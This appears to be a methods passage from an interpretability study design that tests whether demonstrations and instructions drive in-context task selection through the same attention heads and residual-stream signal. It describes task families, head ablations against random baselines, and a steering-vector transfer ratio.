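The tasks come in six families of four, and all tasks in a family accept the same inputs. Given a country, the model names its capital, currency, main language or continent. Given an adjective, it produces the opposite, French translation, Spanish translation or comparative form. The query "hot" has a different correct answer for each adjective task, so the researcher can change the task without changing the query.

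Every query appears in four prompts. Two prompts each contain five demonstrations, written as questions and answers in one and as pairs joined by arrows in the other. The other two contain an instruction, one in each layout. No demonstration has the same answer as the query. The analysis uses queries that the model answers correctly in all four prompts, so that the prompts have the same baseline accuracy.

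The uninformative version of each prompt specifies a different task from the same family. For example, if the intended answer to "hot" is "cold", the prompt might instead contain five French translations or an instruction to translate into French. Both baselines then specify a task, but the wrong one, which makes them more alike than shuffled labels and gibberish would be. A second set of baselines, with shuffled labels and matched random tokens, would show whether the results depend on this choice.

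**Selecting the heads.** Three families serve for selection and three for testing. The researcher scores every head by signed CIE in each of the four prompts, averages the scores over the selection tasks, and keeps helpful and harmful heads apart. The main comparison uses three groups of helpful heads:

- Demonstration heads score high in both layouts with examples and in neither layout with an instruction.
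- Instruction heads score high in both layouts with an instruction and in neither layout with examples.
- Common heads score high in all four prompts.

The heads counted as "high" should make up the same share of the total positive score for each prompt, rather than being a fixed number of heads. The researcher repeats the selection on two halves of the prompts to measure the greatest overlap the method could find. The researcher also repeats it with mean-field deviation as the score. Heads that help in some task families and harm in others need a separate analysis, because averaging their scores hides these opposite effects.

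On the test families, the researcher removes one group of heads at a time and compares the effect with that of removing each of 100 random groups of the same size from the same layers. The random groups exclude all selected heads, including the harmful ones. To remove a group, the researcher replaces its heads' outputs, first with resampled outputs from the uninformative prompt and then with averages over all tasks and both kinds of prompt. The researcher makes each replacement at the last token alone and then at all tokens from the start of the prompt. A conclusion should hold for both replacement values, and any difference between positions would show where in the prompt the heads act.

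The main measure is the margin between the answers to the intended task and the other task:

margin = log P(intended answer) − log P(other task's answer)

For "hot", the margin compares "cold" with "chaud". The researcher also records the log-probability of the intended answer to catch general damage that the margin misses, and does a second run with later components held fixed to measure how much those components compensate.

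**Moving the signal between prompts.** This part tests whether demonstrations and instructions lead to the same signal. For tasks A and B, layer ℓ and layout L, the researcher computes

d(ℓ) = mean h(ℓ; task B, layout L) − mean h(ℓ; task A, layout L)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream at the last token. Both averages use the same queries and layout, so much of what belongs to those cancels. The researcher adds d(ℓ) to new prompts for task A and measures how far the margin moves towards the answer for task B. Success requires the particular answer "chaud" to gain more than other French words such as "froid", because a vector that only favours French would raise them all.

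The effect of a vector from the other kind of prompt needs a realistic ceiling. That ceiling is the effect of a vector from the same kind of prompt in the other layout:

transfer = effect of the vector from the other kind / effect of the vector from the other layout

If a vector from instructions with arrows moves the margin on an instruction in the question-and-answer layout by 3.0 nats, and a vector from demonstrations with arrows moves it by 2.7, the transfer is 2.7/3.0 = 0.9. The change of layout is the same for both vectors, so the ratio isolates the change from instructions to demonstrations.

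The competing hypotheses predict different combinations of results:

| Hypothesis | Removing demonstration or instruction heads | Removing common heads | Transfer between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route | Little more harm than random heads | Both kinds of prompt fail | Near 1 wherever the signal works |
| Two routes to one signal | Each group harms only its own kind of prompt | Little harm, unless the heads act after the routes meet | Low in early layers and near 1 later |
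| Two routes and two signals | Each group harms only its own kind of prompt | Little more harm than random heads | Low in all layers |
| Two routes with shared parts | Each group harms its own kind more and the other somewhat | Both kinds of prompt lose accuracy | Between the extremes |
| Layout matters most | Few heads qualify for either group | Few heads qualify | Hard to measure, because vectors fail even between layouts of one kind |

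The researcher should fix the criteria before looking at the test families. A group would count as sparing one kind of prompt if its loss on those prompts fell within the middle 95 per cent of the random groups' losses, and if the experiment could have detected a loss one-fifth as large as the group's loss on its own kind of prompt. Without the second condition, a small or noisy experiment would seem to show perfect separation.

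Running the experiment on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether the same hypothesis fits both. Both runs should again increase the size of the head groups in steps. If ablating the instruction heads never does more harm than ablating random heads, but the vectors still transfer well, the experiment would support a common signal without showing how the instruction produces it.
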